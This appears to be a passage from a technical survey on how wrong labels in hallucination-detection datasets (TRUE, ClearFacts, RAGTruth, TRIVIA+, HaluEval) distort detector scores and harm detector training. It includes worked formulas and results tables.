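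The Dawid–Skene model produces the same error. Measured against the majority labels, B and C are perfect, while A, the only annotator who followed the rule, wrongly flags 20 of 70 clean responses and gets the worst rating. Since B and C appear never to miss a hallucination, the model gives each of those 20 responses a 0 probability of being hallucinated, and further rounds of estimation change nothing. The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it counts the matching votes of B and C as two separate pieces of evidence.

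A soft label of 0.33 would at least record A's dissent. If A had also forgotten the rule, the label would be 0 and agreement would be perfect. High agreement can therefore conceal a shared mistake, particularly when the annotators have had the same training. Language models used as annotators have the same problem. Nahum and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 between GPT-4's labels under four different prompts, but only 0.52 between four different models. The higher figure measures GPT-4's agreement with itself, so it shows that the model is fairly consistent, but not that its labels are right.

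## How many benchmark labels are wrong, and how does that distort detector scores?

To check how many labels in a dataset are wrong, people can label existing examples again and compare the results with the original labels. This re-annotation is a more direct check than agreement between annotators, which does not show the number of errors. In the re-annotations below, reviewers changed between 6% and about 25% of the yes-or-no labels, depending on the dataset.

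### Four datasets from TRUE

TRUE is a collection of 11 datasets that pair a source with a text and label whether the text is consistent with the source. Nahum and colleagues drew 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets. They had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge every example under four prompts, then averaged the probabilities to get a single label. When this label differed from the original, two experts relabelled the example without seeing either label.

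| Dataset | Texts | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC | Claims based on Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The samples are small, but the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals are still 15.8% for BEGIN and 3.0% for PAWS. In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent".

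The models' confidence was a better guide to label errors than agreement among the original annotators. When the models were more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Annotator agreement would not have identified the datasets with the most errors, because chance-corrected agreement was about 0.70 for BEGIN, MNBM and VitaminC, even though BEGIN's error rate was more than twice VitaminC's.

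Nahum and colleagues then scored nine detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows six of them.

| Detector | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeBERTa with earlier entailment training | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th, unchanged |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7th to 6th |
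| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

DeBERTa is an encoder, and both versions had been fine-tuned on other examples from the same four datasets. Correcting the labels raised the scores of all seven prompted language models but lowered those of both fine-tuned detectors. The fine-tuned detectors probably scored lower because they had learned some of the original annotators' habitual mistakes, and repeating a mistake counts as correct when the test labels contain it too.

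### ClearFacts

Seo and colleagues reviewed 344 disputed examples from a set of 1,749 fact-checking examples. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and called the result ClearFacts. These percentages don't apply to the original datasets as a whole, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out vague statements and balanced the two labels.

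Most of the corrections went from "unsupported" to "supported". The number of unsupported examples fell by about 180, which removing 159 ambiguous examples can't fully explain, and the number of supported examples rose by about 20. Annotators probably make this mistake when they overlook the passage that supports a claim. The errors were unevenly spread across datasets. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, only 21 of 47 "unsupported" examples remained after the review, whereas the labels in SciFact hardly changed.

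The corrections altered the ranking here as well. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the two labels.

| Detector | Before | After | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

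MiniCheck, the only trained fact checker in the comparison, finished half a point behind fourth place, so its exact rank matters little. Its position relative to o1 changed more substantially, from slightly ahead before the review to four points behind after it.

Some of that change comes from removing ambiguous examples. On those examples, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, and MiniCheck had 30.9. o1's score is far worse than guessing, which makes sense because Seo and colleagues reviewed only cases in which a strong model's answer differed from the label, and o1's answers tend to match those of other strong models. If we treat macro F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, removing the ambiguous examples accounts for about half of o1's gain.

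### RAGTruth

The largest corrections concern RAGTruth. Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) covers 408 answers and summaries from the RAGTruth test set. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed these responses independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues also made a broader re-annotation, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 test responses and includes the business descriptions. A language model first checked every response and flagged the annotations of 1,546 (58%) for review. Two researchers then reviewed the flagged responses independently and discussed any disagreements. They added at least one hallucinated span to 676 responses that had none, and found 3.1 times as many spans overall as the original annotators. By their count, about 59% of the test responses contain a hallucination, compared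 with 35% under the original labels.

ClearFacts seems to contradict this. Its sample of 100 RAGTruth examples had 50 supported statements both before and after the review, so Seo and colleagues found little sign of missed hallucinations. But they judged single statements, while Yu and colleagues judged whole responses. Suppose a response contains ten statements and annotators overlook an error in 5% of the statements they pass. About 40% of the responses they pass would then contain an overlooked error, but a sample of 50 supported statements would include only two or three such errors. The sample was also unusual, because the filter that removed vague statements left only about 15% of RAGTruth's statements.

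### What the annotators overlooked

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans in RAGTruth-Enhance by type.

| Type | Share of new spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 38.6% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the response calls it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25.4% | The source says that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, and the response says 100 passengers and 5 crew |
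| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The source says a fraternity would have to prove financial harm in order to sue, and the response says that it cannot |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | The source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the response writes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10.3% | |

The passenger count is wrong by any standard, but an annotator could easily miss it because both numbers look familiar from the source. The "common route" is more debatable, like the loose paraphrase in the ultrasound answer. Generalizations and inferences make up 56% of the new spans, so the size of the increase depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers read.

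Still, many of the new spans are probably real oversights, because even careful readers miss inconsistencies. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts discussed their disagreements, 69.3% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Usually one expert had noticed a problem that the other had not.

The corrected labels may not be complete either. Yu and colleagues' detector splits a response into claims and has a language model check each one against the source. Using GLM-4.7, it found 99.2% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth-Enhance, but its precision was 66.3%. About a third of its flags therefore have no matching label, even after the re-annotation. Some are presumably false alarms, but others may be errors that the reviewers also missed or chose to accept.

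### Random errors in the test labels

The effect of wrong test labels on a detector's score depends on which labels are wrong. Random errors are the simplest case. Let a be the detector's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's own mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term counts responses on which the detector and the label are both right. The second counts those on which both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match. A perfect detector has a = 1 and scores 1 − e, so with 15% wrong labels it would score 0.85. A detector with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.71 on the same labels.

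Random label errors also shrink the measured gap between two detectors to the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). If 15% of labels are wrong (e = 0.15), a 10-point gap shrinks to 7, and a developer needs about twice as many test examples to measure it with the same certainty. The better detector still scores higher on average.

Random labelling errors therefore can't easily explain the ranking changes in TRUE and ClearFacts. Correcting such errors should raise the AUROC of every detector that is better than guessing, yet DeBERTa's fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Its mistakes must have matched those in the original labels more often than they would by chance.

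### Missed and invented hallucinations

Annotators who overlook hallucinations make errors in one direction only, which mainly lowers a good detector's precision. Suppose 1,000 responses include 300 with hallucinations, and annotators marked only 180 of them. A perfect detector flags all 300. It finds every marked response, so its recall is 1.00, but 120 of its flags count as false alarms:

precision = 180 / 300 = 0.60

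F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 1.00 / (0.60 + 1.00) = 0.75

A detector that overlooked the same 120 responses as the annotators would get an F1 of 1. In general, if annotators mark a share c of the hallucinated responses and make no other mistakes, a perfect detector's F1 is 2c / (1 + c).

The numbers in this example are close to those for RAGTruth. If RAGTruth-Enhance is right and all the original marks were valid, the original annotators marked 1 / 1.68, or about 60%, of the hallucinated responses. A perfect detector would then have an F1 of about 75% on the original labels. Several trained detectors score higher, including the original fine-tuned Llama-2-13B at 78.7%. This is possible because they were trained on labels from the same project and could learn which kinds of error its annotators usually left unmarked.

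The effect is much larger for spans. If the 865 spans labelled in RAGTruth++ include all 86 original spans, a detector that found exactly those 865 would have a span-level precision of 0.10 and F1 of 0.18 on the original labels.

The opposite mistake, marking clean responses as hallucinated, is common in ClearFacts and lowers recall. If annotators correctly marked all 300 hallucinated responses but also marked 75 clean ones, a perfect detector would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

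### Errors that detectors and labels share

Chen and colleagues measured these effects by scoring detectors against deliberately degraded versions of the TRIVIA+ test labels. In one version, a language model supplied all the labels, and 74.9% of them were right. In three others, about 15% of the labels were wrong. For the first, they picked annotators at random and replaced final labels with all of those annotators' differing labels. For the second, they picked final labels at random and replaced each with the label of an annotator who had disagreed. For the third, they flipped labels at random.

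One detector was a few-shot judge, a language model with three labelled examples in its prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test labels | Judge's F1 | Judge's accuracy | Wrong labels that the judge repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.738 | |
| From a language model | 0.929 | 0.930 | 88% |
| From dissenting annotators | 0.682 | 0.716 | 43% |
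| Individual dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.684 | 32% |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.656 | 23% |

The judge gave the same answers in every row, but its F1 ranged from 0.613 to 0.929. For random flips, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.667, close to the 0.656 that Chen and colleagues measured. F1 falls because most TRIVIA+ answers are faithful, so most flips relabel a faithful answer as hallucinated. About a quarter of the answers labelled hallucinated are then actually faithful.

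The formula fails for labels from a language model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, it predicts an accuracy of 0.62, but the judge scored 0.93. The formula assumes that the labels and the judge make mistakes independently, but the labels and the judge's answers probably came from the same model. This would explain why the labels are exactly as accurate as the judge without examples. Chen and colleagues give no score for that judge on these labels, presumably because it would be compared with its own answers.

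A more general formula allows for shared mistakes. Let s be the share of responses on which the detector and the label are both wrong. Both are right on a share a − e + s, so

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

For the few-shot judge, a is 0.738, e is 0.251 and the measured accuracy is 0.930, which gives s = 0.22, so the judge and the label are both wrong on about 22% of answers. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen on only about 7%. Wrong labels raise a detector's measured accuracy above its true accuracy if s is greater than e / 2, that is, if the detector repeats more than half of the wrong labels. The few-shot judge repeats 88% of them.

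Labels from dissenting annotators fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mainly on difficult answers, which detectors also tend to get wrong, so some of the errors cancel out. Random flips also affect easy answers, where a wrong label nearly always counts against the detector.

Labels from a language model also distort comparisons between detectors. The F1 scores of the few-shot judge and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B differ by 0.03 on the clean labels but by 0.22 on the language model's labels. With the language model's labels, the fine-tuned model's F1 rises from 0.663 to 0.708, even though its accuracy falls from 0.727 to 0.685. F1 rises because the language model labels about 48% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the clean labels, and F1 tends to be higher when hallucinations are common.

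### Reviewing only the disputed labels

The main objection to the re-annotations of TRUE, ClearFacts and RAGTruth-Enhance is that people mostly reviewed labels that differed from the models' outputs. This misses errors that the models share with the original annotators, so the published error rates could be too low.

The estimates could also be too high, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the models' predictions differ from 200 of 1,000 labels, and 50 of those 200 labels are wrong. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would fix 45 of the wrong labels but also change 15 correct ones. They would report 60 errors instead of 50, and all 60 changes would favour the models. If they had reviewed the other 800 labels as carefully, some of their mistakes would have gone against the models.

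Nahum and colleagues' blind review answers part of this objection. Their experts could not defer to the models, and they rejected the models' labels in most disagreements on three of the four datasets. Scores also improved for models that did not help choose the examples. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.10, as much as PaLM 2's. However, GPT-4o may label texts much as GPT-4 does, so this is only weak evidence that the selection did not affect the results.

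Nahum and colleagues ran a second test on data where experts had scored every example, not only those where a model disagreed with the label. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that crowd workers and experts had already scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the source. Where language models' scores differed from the crowd workers' by more than one point, the experts' scores were usually closer to the models'. This suggests that the disagreements reflected real problems with the crowd workers' labels, though three of the four qualities have nothing to do with hallucination.

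The evidence for the other two re-annotations is weaker. Seo and colleagues' annotators saw the model's reasoning, so their review was not blind. For RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues report that the language model disputed 1,546 responses and that 1,546 responses had different annotations after the review. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed something in every response that the model had disputed. That is surprising because experts reviewing blind sided with models in only 28% to 62% of disputes. A response can need several changes to its spans, which makes at least one change more likely, but the reviewers may also have adopted the model's stricter reading. Yu and colleagues then used the new labels to evaluate their own detector, which also relies on a language model.

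Finding mistakes that models and annotators share requires checking examples on which they agree. Seo and colleagues decided against a full check because preliminary tests had suggested that few of the remaining examples were faulty. Yu and colleagues inspected 70 randomly chosen responses on which the language model and the original annotators agreed, and found more than 98% of the labels correct, or at most one error.

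That result makes a large number of shared mistakes unlikely, but 70 responses is a small sample. With one error in 70, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to nearly 8%, or about 87 of the 1,129 undisputed responses. Yu and colleagues also don't describe the check as blind. A reader who knows that a model and two annotators found nothing wrong with a response may be less likely to notice an error such as 95 passengers becoming 100.

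## How much do wrong training labels harm a detector?

Wrong training labels change the detector itself, unlike wrong test labels, which distort its score. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones, because a detector can average out scattered mistakes but learns those that follow a pattern.

### Three kinds of label noise

With random flips, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when annotators sometimes click the wrong button. With class-dependent noise, the chance differs between hallucinated and clean responses. Annotators who read quickly, for example, may miss many hallucinations but rarely flag a clean response. With example-dependent noise, the chance also depends on what the response contains. Annotators might catch nearly every invented name but overlook most swapped numbers.

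One formula covers all three. Let t be the true probability that a response of a certain kind is hallucinated. Suppose annotators label a share r of the hallucinated ones clean and a share q of the clean ones hallucinated. Training with cross-entropy moves the detector's score p toward the share that they labelled hallucinated, so with enough data

p = (1 − r)t + q(1 − t)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which r and q can differ from one example to the next.

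For random flips, r and q are equal. If both are 15%, p = 0.7t + 0.15, which moves scores toward 0.5 but never across it. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the same responses as one trained on clean labels. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if the flip rate varies between examples, as long as it stays below half and doesn't depend on the true label. Other thresholds have to be adjusted; to flag every response with a true probability above 0.3, a developer would have to set the threshold at 0.36.

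These results assume unlimited data and a flexible model. Menon and colleagues also cite a proof by Long and Servedio that randomly flipped labels can make linear classifiers trained with common loss functions little better than guessing. Many probes on hidden states are linear, so the reassuring results may not apply to them.

### Hallucinations that annotators miss

The re-annotations suggest that RAGTruth's annotators mostly erred in one direction, by overlooking hallucinations. If they never flag a clean response, q is 0 and the formula becomes

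p = (1 − r)t

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags a response when (1 − r)t > 0.5, which means

t > 0.5 / (1 − r)

According to RAGTruth-Enhance, the original annotators missed about 40% of the hallucinated test responses. If they missed the same proportion in the training set, r is 0.4 and the threshold of 0.5 acts like a threshold of 0.83.

| True probability | Score after 15% random flips | Score when annotators miss 40% of hallucinations |
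|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

If annotators miss 40% of hallucinations, a response with an 80% chance of being hallucinated scores only 0.48, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 passes it. Recall falls, while precision tends to rise because the detector flags only the clearest cases. If annotators missed half of all hallucinations, the detector would flag nothing.

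Machine-learning researchers study missed hallucinations as a case of learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compares the problem to medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but don't show that a patient is free of all others. If every hallucination is equally likely to be marked, the detector's scores still rank responses correctly. Dividing each score by the share of hallucinations that annotators marked, here 0.6, recovers the true probability. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 on the original scores flags the same responses as keeping it at 0.5 on the corrected ones.

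To make this correction, a developer has to know r, the share of hallucinations that annotators marked. The developer could estimate r by carefully re-annotating a small random sample and dividing the original hallucination rate by the corrected one.

Tuning the threshold on validation data is a less reliable remedy, because the validation labels usually have the same gaps. For example, if 300 of 1,000 validation responses are hallucinated, annotators might have marked only a random 180 of them.

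| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 300 | 220 |
| Hallucinations among them | 240 | 205 |
| F1, correct labels | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| F1, annotators' labels | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy, correct labels | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy, annotators' labels | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The developer who maximizes F1 on the annotators' labels picks the higher threshold and loses 35 hallucinations. Maximizing balanced accuracy leads to the right choice with either set of labels. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that among measures built from the two error rates, only balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) has this property at all noise rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that AUROC has it too. Both results require the noise to depend only on the class.

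### When some hallucinations are easier to miss

Annotators probably miss some kinds of hallucination more often than others. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that when only some positive examples are labelled, they may be the more obvious ones.

Bekker and Davis prove that the scores keep their order if annotators are more likely to mark a hallucination when its true probability is higher. Dividing the scores by a single number no longer gives correct probabilities, but a suitable threshold still exists.

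The ranking becomes wrong when annotators overlook a certain type of clear error. Suppose 90% of responses with a certain kind of altered number are hallucinated, and annotators miss 70% of those hallucinations. The detector then learns to give responses of this kind a score of 0.27. Suppose also that 40% of responses with a certain kind of loose paraphrase are hallucinated, and annotators miss only 10% of those, which leads to a score of 0.36. Any threshold low enough to flag the altered numbers also flags the paraphrases, most of which are acceptable. Changing the threshold can't fix this, so the detector needs better labels for altered numbers.

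### Adding noise to TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues trained detectors on corrupted versions of the TRIVIA+ labels, using the same four kinds of noise as in their test-label experiment, and scored them on clean test labels. The few-shot judge had only three labelled examples in its prompt, while Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on the whole training set.

| Training labels | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, F1 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, accuracy | Few-shot judge, F1 |
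|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.692 |
| From a language model | 0.643 | 0.701 | |
| From dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| Individual dissenting labels | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.685 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 | 0.687 |

The fine-tuned model lost two to three points of F1. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that example-dependent noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection. Their results don't support this contrast, and they report no significant difference between the two in their discussion. Random flips gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy. The language model's labels lowered F1 the least, even though they contained the most errors.

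Even the overall drop is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, the test set is small, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 on RAGTruth varied by more than this drop between random seeds. If label noise had no effect, the clean run would still have about a one-in-five chance of scoring highest among the five runs.

The experiment may also understate the harm in practice, because the team tuned each threshold on the clean test labels. If noisy labels had only pushed all the scores down, as in the derivation above, the new threshold would have compensated, so the F1 scores mainly reflect damage to the ranking. A developer with only noisy validation labels could see a larger drop in F1.

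Wrong labels hardly affected the few-shot judge because it makes little use of labels. Its F1 was 0.692 with correct examples and 0.694 without any.

Label errors that follow a pattern may do more harm than random ones. Chen and colleagues cite a study of ordinary text classification in which Zhu and colleagues found that BERT coped well with randomly flipped labels but was quite vulnerable to errors from automatic labelling, which depend on the example. TRIVIA+ is too small a test to show whether hallucination detectors behave the same way.

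### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

Nahum and colleagues instead tried to clean existing training labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa encoders on examples from four TRUE datasets, at most 840 from each. They used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, as in their re-annotation, to find labels that conflicted with the models' high-confidence predictions. They then either removed those examples (filtering) or reversed their labels (flipping).

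Both methods raised AUROC on the corrected test labels by up to 4%, and the gain grew as the team required more confidence from the models. This experiment is better controlled than the one on TRIVIA+ because the team averaged each result over five random seeds and also tried filtering or flipping the same number of examples at random. The random changes brought no comparable gain, so neither a smaller training set nor a little extra noise explains the improvement.

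When confidence was high that a label was wrong, flipping the label worked better than removing the example. Nahum and colleagues suggest this is because flipping keeps the training set at its full size and many of the original labels were wrong.

| 100 suspect labels | If 67 are wrong | If 40 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 33 right, 67 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Filter them | none left | none left |
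| Flip them | 67 right, 33 wrong | 40 right, 60 wrong |

At over 95% confidence, where most of the disputed test labels were wrong, flipping turns a harmful group of labels into a useful one. At lower confidence, flipping can make a useful group harmful. In the random controls, where most labels were correct, filtering did less harm than flipping.

The test labels may favour this method somewhat. Experts reviewed only the labels that the models disagreed with, and flipping labels trains the encoder to agree with those same models, so some of the gain could come from copying the models' labelling patterns.

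The team also found signs that DeBERTa had learned the original annotators' tendency to call too many texts inconsistent. Where the original label was right, 36% of texts were consistent and DeBERTa predicted 35%. Where the original label was wrong, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa predicted 36%. This bias makes q in the formula greater than 0. If annotators wrongly flag 20% of clean texts and miss no hallucinations, a threshold of 0.5 acts like one of 0.375, so the detector raises too many false alarms.

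### LettuceDetect on re-annotated responses

If RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, a detector trained on their labels should have high precision and low recall when scored against corrected labels. Yu and colleagues report this pattern at the level of whole responses for LettuceDetect, the tagger trained on RAGTruth.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
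|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Vectara's commercial detector | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.894 | 0.608 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.102 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted directly | 0.861 | 0.630 | | |

LettuceDetect's recall of 0.545 on RAGTruth-Enhance is about what one would expect if it had learned to miss the same hallucinations as the original annotators. A detector that reproduced the original labels exactly would have a recall of 0.60 there. If LettuceDetect found 80% of the responses that the annotators had marked, in line with its F1 on the original labels, those alone would give a recall of 0.48. To reach 0.545, it would have to flag only about one in six of the hallucinated responses that the annotators had missed.

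The span-level results also fit this pattern. LettuceDetect found 29.4% of the hallucinated characters in RAGTruth-Enhance and 13.5% in RAGTruth++. The original annotators had marked roughly 32% and 10% as many spans, respectively, as the reviewers later did, though the match is only approximate because spans and characters are different units. LettuceDetect also flagged nothing in the "common route" response, which the annotators had left unmarked.

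But results from the other detectors weaken this explanation. MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT use no RAGTruth training labels. They prompt a language model to compare variations of an answer or several sampled answers. Their recall is as low as LettuceDetect's or lower, and missed training labels can't explain that. Yu and colleagues had to adapt both methods to judge faithfulness to a source, which may have reduced their performance. Still, a cautious detector, however it was trained, will show high precision and low recall on any test set that counts many subtle errors.

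LettuceDetect may also flag few tokens for reasons other than wrong labels. Hallucinated tokens are rare in its training data, so it will score many uncertain tokens below 0.5 even if every label is right. Small encoders may also miss subtle errors, though GPT-4o mini, a modest language model, finds many of them, with a recall of 0.63. Where the reviewers were just stricter than the original annotators, LettuceDetect correctly learned the original standard.

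Missed labels probably account for part of the low recall, but we can't tell from these results how much. A direct test would be to train the same tagger twice, once on the original labels and once on corrected ones. RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance cover only test responses, so they can't provide the corrected training set. An easier check would be to lower LettuceDetect's threshold. If annotators had missed hallucinations at random, recall should rise sharply with little loss of precision.

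### Training methods that tolerate noise

Some methods change the loss function. With cross-entropy, a wrong label on a response that scores 0.9 produces an update nine times as large as a correct one. The absolute error, L = |y − p|, avoids this. Its values for the two possible labels always add up to 1, so if a share e of labels is flipped at random, the average loss is

(1 − e)L + e(1 − L) = (1 − 2e)L + e

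The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same detector minimizes it with or without the noise. Menon and colleagues credit Ghosh and colleagues with showing that this holds for any loss whose values for the two labels add up to a constant. The factor multiplying the update now has size p(1 − p) = 0.09 whether the label is right or wrong. But a confident mistake by the detector also produces only a small update, so training can be slow to correct it.

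Absolute error doesn't help when annotators miss hallucinations, and it can make the problem worse. It pushes each score toward the label, 0 or 1, that the majority of similar examples have. In the earlier example, annotators labelled only 48% of a group of responses as hallucinated, although 80% were. Cross-entropy gives those responses a score of 0.48, so a lower threshold can still flag them, but absolute error pushes their score toward 0.

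Class-dependent noise needs a different correction. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that a loss can be modified so that its minimizer on noisy labels is the same as the original loss's minimizer on clean ones. For missed hallucinations, one simple modification is to multiply the loss on responses labelled hallucinated by (1 + r) / (1 − r), which is 2.33 when r is 0.4. This restores the effective threshold to 0.5. Like lowering the threshold, it requires an estimate of r and assumes that r is the same for every hallucination.

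Other methods search for the wrong labels, often by picking out examples on which the detector has a high loss during training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that such methods depend heavily on how well the underlying classifier was trained. They can also fail badly when annotators all miss the same kind of error. Suppose every response with a certain kind of altered number is hallucinated, but annotators marked only 30% of them. The detector learns to give these responses a score of 0.3. The loss is then 0.36 on the wrong labels and 1.20 on the correct ones, so the method would flag the correct labels. Judges that were never trained on the labels, like those that Nahum and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

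*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) combines several of these ideas for general text classification. A fine-tuned model first separates examples that look clean from those that look noisy. GPT-4o then relabels the noisy ones, guided by clean examples in its prompt. Because GPT-4o also makes mistakes, the final classifier learns from the relabelled examples with a noise-tolerant loss. This is a more careful form of flipping, but it still depends on the first step identifying the noisy labels correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that noise-handling methods didn't always improve BERT and sometimes made it worse, so a developer should use a small set of trusted labels to compare them with ordinary training.

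### More labels or better ones

A developer with a fixed budget can label many responses once or fewer responses several times. Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the training signal by 1 − 2e, just as it does the measured gaps between detectors, so training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if they were all correct.

At the accuracies estimated earlier for TRIVIA+ (77% for one annotator and 87% for a majority of three), 3,000 responses with one label each are as useful for training as about 875 perfectly labelled ones, while 1,000 responses with three labels each are as useful as about 535. Single labels do at least as well throughout, though their advantage almost disappears for clear-cut responses. If mistakes are random, it is therefore better to train on more responses labelled once than on fewer labelled three times. In a test set, however,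 wrong labels bias the score no matter how many responses the set contains.

The calculation doesn't apply to mistakes with a pattern. If annotators consistently overlook altered numbers, ten times as many labels from them will teach the detector to give altered numbers the same low score, only more precisely. The money is better spent on clearer guidelines or on re-annotating the kinds of response that annotators are likely to mislabel.

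In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence that label quality matters. They had several language models mark errors in solutions to maths problems, and compared the combined marks with reference labels from two stronger models.

| Models marking the errors | F1, plain average | F1, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
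| Four models | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Without the smallest model | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only | 70.0 | 78.8 |

Adding weaker annotator models to a plain average made the labels worse. Min and colleagues fixed this by fitting a weight for each model on a small validation set with reference labels. Detectors trained on the weighted labels consistently did better than those trained on a plain average of the same marks or on labels from o4-mini alone. A few trusted labels were therefore enough to improve a much larger set of less trusted ones, although the trusted labels came from GPT-5 and o3, not from people.

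## Can machine-made labels replace human annotation?

Machine-made labels cost a tiny fraction of what human labels do, so developers already train many detectors without paying annotators. Some developers insert errors into correct text. Others ask a language model to judge existing text, or compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. Each method produces its own kind of labelling mistake, and a detector can learn those mistakes along with the task.

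### Injected hallucinations in HaluEval

With injection, the developer introduces errors into correct text, and so knows the label in advance and often the exact span that is wrong. HaluEval, a widely used dataset from 2023, uses this method for its question-answering part. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote incorrect answers to questions from HotpotQA, an older dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Half of the roughly 20,000 examples are hallucinated.

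Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of detector on HaluEval and on two datasets of natural hallucinations. They also ran an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all three.

| Test set | Hallucinations | F1, fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval answers | Injected | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth answers | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

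HaluEval is easier than TRIVIA+, partly because hallucinations are more common in it, which raises F1, and partly because its sources are much shorter (a median of 321 characters, against 2,800). These differences help the judge too, but its F1 is only 0.13 higher on HaluEval than on TRIVIA+, while the fine-tuned model's is 0.33 higher. The fine-tuned model easily beats the judge on HaluEval but has no advantage on TRIVIA+, so it probably learned something from HaluEval's training examples that has little to do with checking an answer against its source.

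Chen and colleagues plotted the examples using the internal representations of an entailment model. HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from the correct ones, but natural hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers. The researchers did not identify the cues that separate the HaluEval answers. One likely cue is authorship, since GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers and the correct ones came from the original dataset, where an answer is often just a name or a date.

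Suppose the correct answer is "Delhi" and the model's wrong answer is "The company has its head office in Mumbai". If 95% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones were full sentences, a detector could get an F1 of 0.95 by flagging every full sentence, without reading the source. In natural data, the same model writes the correct and the wrong answers, so this rule would be nearly useless. A developer can test for such shortcuts by training a second detector on the answers alone. If its score stays close to 0.996, the dataset does not measure faithfulness.

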